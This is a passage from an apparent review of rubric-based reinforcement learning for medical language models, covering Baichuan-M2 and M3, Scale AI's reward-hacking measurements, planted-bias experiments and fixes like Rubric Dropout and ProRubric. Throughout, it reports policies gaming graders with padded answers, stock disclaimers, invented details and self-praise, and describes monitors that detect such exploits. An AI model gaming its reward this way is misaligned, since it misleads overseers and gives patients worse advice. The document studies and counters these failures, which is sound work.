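Partial credit therefore improved the final model by up to 14 points, almost to the level of GPT-OSS-120B (50.8%), an open model from OpenAI about nine times the size. But Ahmadi and colleagues didn't report a model trained with pass/fail scores, so the claim that partial credit trains a better model is based only on the arithmetic of uniform groups.

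Partial credit also can't explain the whole gain, because both versions of Rubrics as Rewards give it. The misworded criteria may have held back the version with fixed weights. Longer answers may also explain part of the gain, because they can meet more criteria. The two best models took almost 10 seconds to answer on average, compared with about 6 for the versions trained with Rubrics as Rewards and 5 for the starting model. GPT-OSS-120B was also the grader in both training and testing.

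A clinician on the research team reviewed 56 answers from the model with the highest accuracy and found 61% of them clinically acceptable. One answer was rated unsafe, which the paper's summary reports as fewer than 2%. On a separate scale, the clinician judged that eight answers (14%) could cause serious or life-threatening harm if someone acted on them without further medical advice. The most common fault was failing to ask for missing information. The clinician didn't review the starting model, so it isn't known whether training made the answers safer.

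### Baichuan-M2: rules, rubrics and simulated patients

Baichuan used partial credit on a much larger scale. *Baichuan-M2* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that went through further training on medical texts, supervised fine-tuning on two million examples, and then three stages of reinforcement learning.

The first stage used fixed rules to score answers. The questions covered mathematics, programming, medical knowledge and diagnosis, and each had a single definite answer. Baichuan kept a question only if stronger models agreed with the reference answer, if it required reasoning, and if its difficulty suited the policy. The company reports clear gains on complex diagnosis and treatment planning, and smaller ones on questions that mainly test knowledge.

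The second stage used rubrics for open questions, such as how to explain a treatment plan or follow up after an operation. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes a project in which combining correctness checks for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

To produce rubrics in bulk, Baichuan trained a model to write them:

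1. Medical experts set out the qualities to assess, including diagnostic accuracy, communication and safety.
2. Language models proposed criteria for each case.
3. Experts chose the criteria that fitted the case and gave each a weight from −10 to 10.
4. Language models expanded these examples into a larger training set for the rubric generator.

Baichuan tested the generator on 100 cases for which experts had selected criteria. It used GPT-4.1 to compare the generated criteria with the experts' criteria, and the two were judged consistent 92.7% of the time. The test was lenient because two criteria counted as consistent if they assessed the same quality. For example, a criterion about the right insulin dose and one about the right type of insulin could both count as treatment appropriateness. The test also did not take the criteria's weights into account.

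When one prompt covered both positive and negative criteria, the grader often mishandled the negative ones, judging whether the answer was good instead of checking for the harmful behavior. Baichuan therefore wrote a separate prompt for each kind, so the grader decides whether an answer is acceptable under a positive criterion or unacceptable under a negative one.

### Keeping the answers short

A policy can raise its rubric score by covering every point that might be on the list, and M2's answers grew long. Baichuan added a bonus for short answers, where *L* is the length in tokens:

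$$R_{\text{length}} = \frac{4}{\sqrt{L}}$$

The policy receives the bonus for an answer only if the group's scores are high enough overall and the answer isn't among the weakest. The formula sets the cutoff for individual answers at the score that about 80% of the group reach, although the report describes the bonus as a reward for high-performing answers.

A 1,600-token answer earns a bonus of 0.10 and a 6,400-token answer earns 0.05, so adding 4,800 tokens to the shorter answer would still raise the total reward if they met criteria worth more than 5% of the rubric. In Baichuan's experiment, the bonus shortened the answers while scores on a sample of HealthBench continued to rise.

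Baichuan also removed the penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, because the penalty limited the growth of the reward. Removing it may have made the reward easier to exploit.

### Practice with a simulated patient

In the third stage, M2 talked with a simulated patient made up of language models following a script. The script combined a real, de-identified medical record with a personality and a social background. An introverted patient might offer little information, and one with money worries might resist an expensive treatment. One part of the simulator wrote the replies, another checked them against the record, and a third determined when to end the conversation.

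After each exchange, the generator wrote a new rubric based on the conversation so far, and the grader used it to score the policy's next reply. The criteria could therefore reflect what the patient had just revealed. However, each reward covered only a fragment of a conversation. This stage did not directly reward the quality of the consultation as a whole, which Baichuan left for later work.

### M2's results

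M2 scored 60.1 on HealthBench when it appeared in 2025. According to the news outlet TMTPost, GPT-OSS-120B scored 57.6. On the benchmark's 1,000 hardest questions, M2 scored 34.7. Of the models Baichuan compared, only GPT-5 scored higher, at 46.2. HealthBench also grades answers with weighted rubrics, so M2's training closely resembled the test. Baichuan didn't report results with any of the three stages removed, so the rubrics' contribution is unknown.

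Medical experts also compared M2 with GPT-OSS-120B on 57 complex cases from Chinese hospitals. They preferred M2's communication in 67% of comparisons, its diagnosis in 43%, its treatment in 37% and its safety in 34%. The remaining comparisons were either ties or preferences for GPT-OSS-120B. M2 was ahead in all four areas, by the most in communication and the least in safety.

An example from Baichuan shows how rubric training can favor answers that cover many topics. A junior doctor asks whether to raise a pregnant patient's insulin from 16 units to 20. M2 recommends 18, then also covers insulin pumps, an anesthesia consultation for the delivery and the wording of a note for the patient's file. Baichuan writes that GPT-OSS-120B overlooked the risk of low blood sugar on the same question, but the GPT-OSS-120B answer printed in Baichuan's appendix includes several warnings about that risk.

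### Why M3 needed a check on facts

Baichuan reported the drawbacks of M2's training when it introduced M3, a 235-billion-parameter model, in February 2026. Once M2 met the common criteria, it could raise its reward slightly by adding rarer clinical details, some of which were false. The rubrics for these questions depended only on the question, so they stayed the same throughout training, and M2 learned to exploit them with long answers, defensive stock phrases and invented details.

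M3 therefore has a second set of criteria that changes during training. A language model looks for answers that score well despite a hidden fault and drafts a criterion against that fault. After human experts check the draft, Baichuan adds the criterion only if the fault is common, and removes it once the policy stops making the mistake.

To detect false claims more directly, Baichuan built a fact-checking system. An 8-billion-parameter model splits each answer into separate claims. A second model searches clinical guidelines and other medical sources, and labels each claim supported, refuted or uncertain. The system reuses verdicts for claims with nearly the same meaning, which cut outside searches by about 85%. Baichuan acknowledges that reusing verdicts can confuse claims that differ only in a dose. The claim-splitting model found only 73% of the claims that GPT-5 found in the same answers,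 so many false claims may never have reached the fact-checker.

### Two ways to cheat a false-claim rate

The obvious next step is to subtract the share of false claims from the reward:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \alpha\,\frac{N_{\text{false}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

*R*_task is the rubric reward, and α sets the size of the penalty. A policy can lower the share of false claims without correcting any of them. Suppose an answer makes ten claims and two are false, a share of 20%. If the policy adds ten true but trivial statements, such as "the heart pumps blood", the share falls to 10%, but the patient still reads both false claims.

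A policy can also lower its false-claim rate by saying less. If it makes three safe statements and advises a visit to the doctor, its false-claim rate is zero, but it may leave out the diagnosis or treatment the patient needed. It also stops attempting the difficult reasoning it could learn from. *Baichuan-M3* calls this "penalty-induced conservatism".

### A weighted penalty

Baichuan's replacement first groups claims with nearly the same meaning and keeps one from each group, so repeating a true statement in different words no longer helps. Each remaining claim *k* gets a weight *s*ₖ, which is its highest similarity in meaning to any sentence in the answer. The penalty is

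$$R_{\text{fact}} = -\frac{\sum_k s_k f_k}{\sum_k s_k}$$

where *f*ₖ is 1 if the claim is refuted or uncertain and 0 if it is supported. If four claims have weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the penalty is −0.9/3.0 = −0.30 when only the first is false and −0.20 when only the last is.

Baichuan intends the weights to penalize errors in the central diagnosis more than errors in marginal remarks. But a claim's resemblance to the sentence it comes from is a poor measure of its importance. "The heart pumps blood" matches its sentence almost perfectly and would get a weight near 1, while a dose in the middle of a long sentence may get a lower weight. Ten different trivial facts could therefore still dilute the penalty. Grouping similar claims has the same weakness as reusing verdicts, because it could merge a correct dose with a wrong one.

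### A penalty that grows with the task reward

To counter excessive caution, Baichuan multiplies the penalty by a factor λ that depends on how well the answer meets the rubric:

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-50\,(R_{\text{task}} - 0.85)}}, \qquad R = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda R_{\text{fact}}$$

The factor is close to 0 when the task reward is below 0.75 and close to 1 when it is above 0.95. The policy can thus learn to give useful answers before false claims reduce its reward much. The table shows the total reward for an answer with a penalty of −0.20, as in the example, and for one with a penalty of −0.05.

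| Task reward | λ | Total, penalty −0.20 | Total, penalty −0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

With the smaller penalty, the total reward always rises with the task reward, but with the larger one it falls as the task reward rises from 0.80 to 0.90, and is still lower at 0.95 than at 0.80. A policy that can't tell which of its claims are false could therefore increase its total by meeting fewer criteria. Any penalty above 0.08 causes such a drop somewhere in the range. Correcting the errors would increase the total more, by about 0.20 at a task reward of 0.95, but only if the policy can find them. Baichuan doesn't discuss this drop or report whether it affected training.

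M3 reverses the priorities of MedAgent-R1, which put evidence first. When an answer's task reward is below 0.75, false claims barely reduce its reward unless the rubric itself penalizes them. That may be reasonable early in training, but if answers to a hard question never reach 0.75, the penalty for false claims has almost no effect on them throughout training.

### What the penalty changed

Baichuan trained three versions from the same checkpoint.

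- **Task reward only.** This version had the best medical performance, with a HealthBench score of about 0.68, but its rate of false claims rose to about 8%.
- **Fixed penalty.** Subtracting the plain false-claim rate brought false claims down, but medical performance fell sharply, as the warning about excessive caution would predict.
- **Weighted penalty with the changing factor.** False claims fell to about 3.5%, and the HealthBench score was about 0.665.

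The third version kept nearly all the medical performance and removed more than half of the false claims. Baichuan introduced the weights and the changing factor together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. The finished models show a similar trade-off.

| Model | HealthBench score | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2 | 60.1 | 5.73% | 5.43% |
| Baichuan-M3 without the factuality penalty | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
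| Baichuan-M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% |

The penalty lowered M3's HealthBench score by about one point and nearly halved its rate of refuted claims, to about the same as GPT-5.2's. On the hardest HealthBench questions, M3 scored 44.4 and GPT-5.2 scored 42.0.

These percentages are also shares of all claims, so padding could lower them, as it could the simple penalty. Baichuan doesn't report how many claims each model made per answer, so readers can't tell how many fewer false statements a patient would see. The test also used a more careful version of the fact-checking system from training, in which GPT-5 split the answers into claims and new searches replaced stored verdicts. This version should catch more errors, but it may miss some of the same ones as the original.

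Baichuan also examined why M3 made fewer false claims by testing whether each claim agreed with the model's apparent knowledge. After training with the penalty, 44.9% of the refuted claims matched the model's mistaken knowledge, a higher share than before. The company concludes that the penalty taught M3 to stay within its knowledge. It also concludes that most of the remaining errors are "honest", which is an overstatement because 44.9% is less than half. The other refuted claims at least partly conflicted with the model's apparent knowledge, so better use of that knowledge might still prevent many errors.

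## Rubric training experiments in which scores rose and answers got worse

Baichuan noticed that M2's answers grew longer and picked up invented details as its rubric scores rose, but it didn't report how much of the rise was undeserved. In May 2026, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, the company behind *Rubrics as Rewards*, measured this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish two ways a rubric score can mislead. The grader may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important, so that even a perfect grader would reward worse answers.

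### One policy, two graders

The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on about 12,500 medical questions, each with its own rubric. The reward was the weighted rubric score, as in Baichuan's formula. They did two runs that differed only in the grader. One used GPT-4o mini, a cheap model that *Rubrics as Rewards* had also used, and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs more to run.

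Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's answers against the same rubrics throughout training, but their verdicts did not affect the reward. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o mini agreed with the majority of the three on 83% of the medical criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%. GPT-4o mini, the weaker grader, was more often too lenient than too strict, giving credit that the majority refused in 10.3% of its verdicts and refusing credit that the majority gave in 6.8%.

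### How much of the new credit was false

To see what training was teaching the policy, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria for which it had just started to earn credit. Every 25 training steps, they compared its answers to 300 test questions with its answers at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three judges reject:

$$\text{Exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

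Here *w*ₖ is the weight of criterion *k*. *N*ₖ is 1 if the training grader credits the criterion now but didn't at the previous check, and *J*ₖ is 1 if all three judges reject it. Suppose the policy newly earns credit for three criteria with weights of 10, 5 and 3, and the judges unanimously reject only the second. The rate is 5/18, or 28%. If one judge had accepted that criterion, the rate would be 0, so the measure probably understates the problem.

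The rate rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak grader but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. For models with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained with the weak grader, the rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so using a larger policy did not prevent the increase.

Part of such a rise could happen without any new exploit, because the grader's ordinary mistakes make up more of the new credit as a policy runs out of criteria it can learn to meet. But scores on HealthBench, whose rubrics were not used in training, also fell in the run with the weak grader.

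| Training step | HealthBench score, weak grader | HealthBench score, strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

After step 200, the policy trained with the weak grader lost 1.5 points, about a fifth of its earlier gain, while its training reward kept rising. It still finished well above the untrained model. The decline is small, and the team ran each configuration only once, so another run might peak at a different step or fall by a different amount.

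The three judges also make mistakes. The team compared all the graders with medical experts on about 3,200 verdicts, using macro F1, which gives equal weight to passes and fails. The judges scored between 79.7 and 80.9, the strong grader (GPT-OSS-120B) scored 80.2, and the weak grader (GPT-4o mini) scored 76.3. By this measure the strong grader is as good as the judges, so some of the 15% to 21% may be the judges' mistakes. The weak grader's lower score supports the contrast between the two runs.

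### Half-met, implied and off-target criteria

GPT-5.4 described the cause of each of the roughly 53,000 false credits across the medical runs and two parallel runs on science questions. The errors fell into three groups of similar size. The published descriptions don't include the medical content, but the example of the man with chest pain who took sildenafil last night can illustrate each group.

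- **Half-met criteria (36%).** The criterion requires the answer to tell him to call an ambulance and to tell the crew about the sildenafil. The answer mentions only the ambulance, and the grader gives full credit.
- **Implied content (35%).** The criterion requires a statement that nitroglycerin is dangerous after sildenafil. The answer advises him to check with a pharmacist before taking anything new. The grader infers the warning, although the man may not.
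- **Loose matching (29%).** The criterion requires the answer to say that he must avoid nitroglycerin for at least 24 hours after sildenafil. The answer remarks that sildenafil can affect blood pressure, and the grader accepts it because the topic is right.

GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. A better grader therefore makes fewer errors but still makes every type. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements might prevent many of the errors on half-met criteria, though the team didn't test this.

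### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Paying three leading models to check every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper warning sign, which they call the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, sample ten answers to each question, and ask how likely the same policy would have been to write those answers without seeing the rubric:

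$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question and rubric})\big]$$

Both logarithms are averages per token. If the policy gives its rubric-guided answers an average of −0.5 with the rubric in view and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.4. A gap closer to zero means that the policy has learned to write without the rubric what it would write with it. The policy has a lot to learn, because the untrained model earned 75% of the rubric's weight from the three judges when it could read the criteria, while no policy trained with the weak grader got above 38% without them in the 7B medical run.

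Within each run, the gap closely followed the judges' scores, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak grader, the gap peaked partway through training, at about the same time as the judges' scores, while the training reward did not indicate that training should stop. The practical benefit was modest. Across the three model sizes, stopping at the peak of the gap lost at most 0.13 points on the judges' 100-point scale, while stopping at the peak of the training reward lost between 0.45 and 1.81.

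The signal also can't reveal a flaw in the rubric, since it measures how close the policy is to the answers the rubric rewards. With the strong grader, the gap kept shrinking until the end of the run, even though the final answers were worse than the untrained model's by another measure.

### Planting a bias in the grader

Real graders have many overlapping biases, so it's hard to tell which one a policy has exploited, or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (June 2026) solved this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding a known bias to the reward. One model graded each answer against the rubric. A second checked for a feature the researchers had chosen, such as self-praise, and added 0.5 to the reward if it was present. Because the researchers recorded the two scores separately, they could see when the policy began to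 get the bonus without giving better answers.

The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model on HealthBench with one planted bias at a time, each a reward bonus for answers with a particular feature. They counted an exploit as starting at the step when the bonus had clearly raised the reward and the feature had become common in top-scoring answers. The odds ratio, calculated over the first 60 steps, before any exploit took hold, is the odds that a good answer contained the feature divided by the odds that a poor one did.

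| Planted bias | Early odds ratio | Step at which the exploit began | Final HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 47.4 |
| Polite or reassuring closings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Stock phrases such as "feel free" | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

The untrained model scored 42.8, so the self-praising policy ended up worse than before training, and the other two biases erased most of the improvement. A plausible explanation for the order in which the exploits began is that good answers often end with a friendly offer of further help, so ordinary training reinforces that habit from the start. Self-praise appeared more often in poor answers, and the policy took much longer to start exploiting it. The same order held for three biases in a parallel experiment on following instructions. On HealthBench, the policy never learned to exploit a fourth bias, towards a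 particular layout. These are few cases, but they suggest that developers should first expect exploits that resemble good practice.

Wang and colleagues then built an agent to find where an exploit starts, using an ordinary training log that contains the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores but not the separate bonus. The agent compares early and late answers, proposes a possible shortcut, and counts how often it appears at different steps to narrow the search. On the three HealthBench runs, it placed the start at steps 75, 86 and 454, each within seven steps of the true start, and cost about five cents per run in model fees. Simpler monitors that judged sampled steps one at a time missed all three exploits. A single answer ending in "feel free to ask" looks normal, and the problem is visible only when nearly every answer ends that way.

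The agent detects exploitation but doesn't correct it, and the test couldn't measure its false alarm rate because all six logs contained an exploit. Planted phrases are also easier to count than half-met criteria, which have no wording in common.

### Hiding part of the rubric at each step

One remedy for grader errors is to make each criterion a less reliable source of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) drops a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step and computes the reward from the rest, using the same remaining criteria for all answers to a question. A policy that has learned to satisfy "well organized" by adding a row of headings then gets no reward for the headings on many steps.

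Without this change, an eight-billion-parameter model graded by GPT-4o mini behaved much like the Scale AI policy. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, also scored the model's answers to the hardest HealthBench questions. Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600, while GPT-4o mini's score on the same questions climbed to 72%. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists.

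Dropping about half of the criteria raised the late average to 30.1%. The average rose from 23.2% to 26.2% for a four-billion-parameter model but didn't change for the smallest model, which had 1.7 billion. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Yang and colleagues also gave more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers in a group. This did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, possibly because the policy was learning to exploit those criteria.

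The peak scores were almost the same with and without dropout (31.5% and 31.2% for the largest model). Dropout therefore slows the decline but doesn't produce a better model than stopping training near step 240 would. It is useful for developers who can't tell when the peak has passed.

### When a good grader prefers the worse answer

Mahmoud and colleagues next examined the policy trained with the strong grader, where false credit was limited. They compared its final answers with the untrained model's on 500 medical questions, using three models as judges. With the rubrics, the judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, the same judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

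| Quality, rated without the rubric | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved. The overall rating fell more than twice as much with the weak grader as with the stronger one, so better grading reduced the decline but didn't prevent it.

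The gap was probably wider because the judges were instructed to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. Judges given a different prompt, or a panel of physicians, might have given completeness more weight. The reversal was also much milder on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell by only 0.24 and the judges without rubrics preferred the untrained model on 57% of the questions that produced a clear winner under both methods. The researchers connect the milder results to HealthBench's better-balanced rubrics, but those rubrics can't explain the smaller fall in ratings because neither the training nor these judges used them.

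### Ninety percent of the points for including something

The team attributes the reversal to rubrics mostly listing what an answer should contain. A language model classified nearly 13,000 criteria from the training collection, and those that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require an answer to be correct or to avoid something carried 8.6%. A rubric writer can list the facts that belong in an answer about chest pain, but can't list every false or irrelevant thing a model might add.

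Training raised the share of "include" criteria that the policy met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

Scores for safety disclaimers rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, yet the judges' rating for safety went down slightly. A typical criterion is whether the answer advises the user to consult a healthcare provider before taking any action. One stock sentence at the end of every answer satisfies it, but doesn't help patients judge whether their case is urgent. For the man with chest pain, that sentence would earn the points even if the answer never mentioned an ambulance, and a reader who followed the advice literally would lose time.

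The answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. To see whether the rubric was involved, the researchers followed each question through training. Comparing different questions would be misleading because hard questions have both lower rubric scores and more errors. For a given question, answers that met more of the "include" criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), make more claims (0.44) and make more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false was not correlated with the number of criteria met (−0.01). A penalty on that share, like the simple one that Baichuan tried to improve on, would therefore barely change as answers followed this pattern.

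These are correlations within a single training run, so something else in the training could have both lengthened the answers and raised the rubric score. Establishing the cause would require changing the rubric and training again.

### Subtracting points for wrong claims

One such change is to penalize errors. Under yes-or-no grading, an answer that gets a fact wrong receives the same zero as one that omits it, so the model loses nothing by guessing. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) has the grader mark each criterion as correct (+1), missing (0) or wrong (−1). An answer that meets two of three criteria and gets the third wrong then scores 0.33 instead of 0.67, the same as an answer that meets one and omits two.

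This raised a four-billion-parameter model's score on the hardest HealthBench questions from 32.7 to 36.4. The rubric author doesn't have to predict specific mistakes, because the grader decides what counts as wrong. The grader could still miss errors on subjects that no criterion mentions, so Zhu and colleagues add two general criteria to every rubric, for factual correctness and appropriateness.

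HealthBench also mostly rewards inclusion, so the gain doesn't show that people would prefer the answers. The team's results on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions about its output, give reason for doubt. The model scored 87.3% before training, 45.3% after training on the rubrics with yes-or-no grading, and 44.4% with three-way verdicts. A version trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs whenever a whole group had tied rewards scored 74.7%. The team trained each version once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

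*RubricArmor* (2026) proposes to intervene earlier, by finding and repairing defects in the rubrics before training starts.

### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) attributes much of the decline in answer quality to using a weighted sum as the reward, which lets a policy that misses the decisive recommendation make up the points with easier items. The researchers trained four- and eight-billion-parameter Qwen models on medical rubrics, three times each, and measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the usual score on each question's own criteria. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

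For the smaller model, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Much of the fall came in the first 50 of 300 steps. When one user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion was that the referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the parent from seeking care.

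Even before training, the reward gave more credit for naming a rubric item than for making the most important recommendation. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and rescored them on a 100-point scale. Naming one more rubric item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, no more than a neutral paraphrase did.

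Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in that group. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its points if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. For a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric sorted 32 separate criteria into four groups: recognising the emergency, the possible causes, the expected tests and clear communication.

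The result depends on which criteria share a group. The table shows two ways to group the four criteria for the man with chest pain, both without failure clauses. The first pairs the ambulance with not recommending nitroglycerin, and the drug warning with rest. The second pairs the ambulance with rest, and the drug warning with not recommending nitroglycerin.

| Answer | Weighted sum | First grouping | Second grouping |
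|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance, drug warning and rest | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ambulance and rest | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Ambulance and rest, but take the nitroglycerin | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| "Please see a doctor soon" | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first grouping removes all credit from the potentially fatal answer, but the vague answer then gets the same score. The second gives the potentially fatal answer the same reward as an answer that never recommends the drug. Points still add up across groups, so an answer with a dangerous error in one group can earn full credit in another.

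### What restored appropriateness

The researchers trained the smaller model under many variations of the reward.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, more weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, strong penalty for drifting from the original model | 49.3 | 28.4 |
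| Weighted sum, one added criterion for answering what was asked | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, moderate penalty for drift | 48.0 | 30.5 |
| ProRubric, one added criterion for answering what was asked | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Shorter answers and new weights made almost no difference. The strong penalty for drift restored appropriateness mainly by preventing the model from learning much. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. A single overall score did as well as ProRubric without needing groups, which agrees with the finding in *Rubrics as Rewards* that this kind of score worked best.

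*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents these results as a correction to the Scale AI account, in which the problem is what rubrics leave out. The table supports both explanations. Adding one missing criterion, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, recovered 8.2 points, and grouping recovered 8.9. The researchers set the added criterion aside because it closely matches what the appropriateness test checks. That is a fair reason not to count it as part of their method, but the gain still shows that adding what a rubric lacks can repair some of the damage. ProRubric with the added criterion did better than either change alone but still left the model 11 points below where it started.

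The judge here is again a model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians on HealthBench's criteria almost as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65, on a scale with a maximum of 1). Judges from different model families ranked the training methods similarly but disagreed about whether ProRubric had improved on the untrained model. In blind comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's answers in 67% of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80%.

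The best appropriateness score came from a method that used no reward during training. The researchers took the answer that scored highest against a rubric from each set of six samples, then fine-tuned the model on those answers. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and HealthBench coverage matched ProRubric's. The policy only copied the selected answers, so it could not search for new ways to raise the rubric score. However, fine-tuning lowered accuracy on MedQA exam questions by 5.7 points, while ProRubric left it unchanged.

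## Simulated consultations and cancer treatment plans: rewarding what is checked before a decision

The rubric experiments graded single replies. In a consultation, a model also has to decide what to ask before it acts, and a reward for the final decision doesn't show whether it asked enough. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, studied this by training a four-billion-parameter version of Google's MedGemma in three simulators. They wrote the simulators with fixed rules, so a program can compute the best strategy exactly. Nobody could work out the ideal consultation with Baichuan's simulated patients, because language models played them.

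| Task | Findings the policy can ask about | Possible actions | Hidden condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication refill | 12 | 5 | No, moderate or high risk |
| Acute chest or abdominal pain | 18 | 5 | No, moderate or high risk |
| Dose of a blood thinner | 6 | 3 | Nine combinations of clotting and bleeding risk |

Each case starts with a short description, such as an adult with acute chest pain, and no test results. On each turn, the policy either asks about one finding or ends the case by choosing an action. The simulator replies, always truthfully, that the finding is present or absent. The outcome-only reward is

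$$R = U(\mu, a) - 0.03\,n$$

Here μ is the patient's hidden condition, *a* is the chosen action, *U* is the value the researchers assigned to that action for that condition, and *n* is the number of questions. A question is worth asking only if it is likely to raise *U* by more than 0.03.

Before training, the researchers confirmed that asking questions was useful. In the diagnosis simulator, the best strategy scores 0.161 more than the best single action taken without asking anything. They also sampled 12 dialogues per case from the untrained model to see whether it ever succeeded, since training can't reinforce a strategy that the model never tries.

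### An emergency after one question

One test patient has abdominal pain and a hidden emergency. The best strategy asks about four findings and then starts emergency treatment. That treatment is worth 0.95 for this patient and the questions subtract 0.12, so the reward is 0.83. After outcome-only training, the policy most often asked one question and admitted the patient. Admission is worth 0.20 and the question subtracts 0.03, so the reward was 0.17.

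Only 2 of the 60 test cases for diagnosis were high-risk. Raising the reward from 0.17 to 0.83 in both would add 0.022 to the average over all 60 cases, but asking three more questions in each of the other 58 would subtract 0.087. If the answers changed the decision only in high-risk cases, a policy would score higher on average by acting after one question, unless at least 12% of cases were high-risk.

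In the simulator, however, the answers also change decisions about moderate cases, and the strategy that maximises the outcome-only policy's training reward asks 3.9 questions per case on average. The policy did not learn this strategy in training, so its one-question habit scored below the best available, although Murphy and Saenz describe the habit as exploiting the reward. In the rubric experiments, by contrast, worse answers earned higher scores.

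The way GRPO normalizes rewards may be one reason for the failure. Suppose two of eight dialogues about an emergency earn 0.83 and six earn 0.17. The two better dialogues get an advantage of +1.73. Now suppose all eight dialogues about a mild case end in the right action, but two ask one question and six ask four. Their rewards differ by only 0.09, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the two shorter dialogues also get +1.73. GRPO therefore reinforces asking three fewer questions as strongly as treating an emergency correctly, and mild cases are far more common. The policy sees no findings at the start, so it can't tell the two kinds of patient apart until it asks questions.

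### Credit for reducing uncertainty

Murphy and Saenz's main remedy adds credit for informative questions. The simulator's rules specify how common each finding is in each condition, so a program can update the probabilities of the conditions after every answer. It measures the remaining uncertainty by the entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, which is 0 when one condition is certain. The training reward becomes

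$$R_{\text{train}} = U(\mu, a) - 0.03\,n + \lambda \sum_t (H_{t-1} - H_t)$$

where *H*ₜ is the entropy after question *t* and λ is the weight of the credit, set to 0.2 for diagnosis. This is a process reward that a fixed rule computes. Unlike the rewards for reasoning text in Clinical-R1 and MedCalc-R1, it scores the information that the policy obtains.

Suppose the chances of no, moderate and high risk are 50%, 40% and 10% before a question. The table shows two possible answers.

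| Answer | Chances afterwards | Entropy | Credit | Credit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 80%, 15%, 5% | 0.94 → 0.61 | 0.066 | +0.036 |
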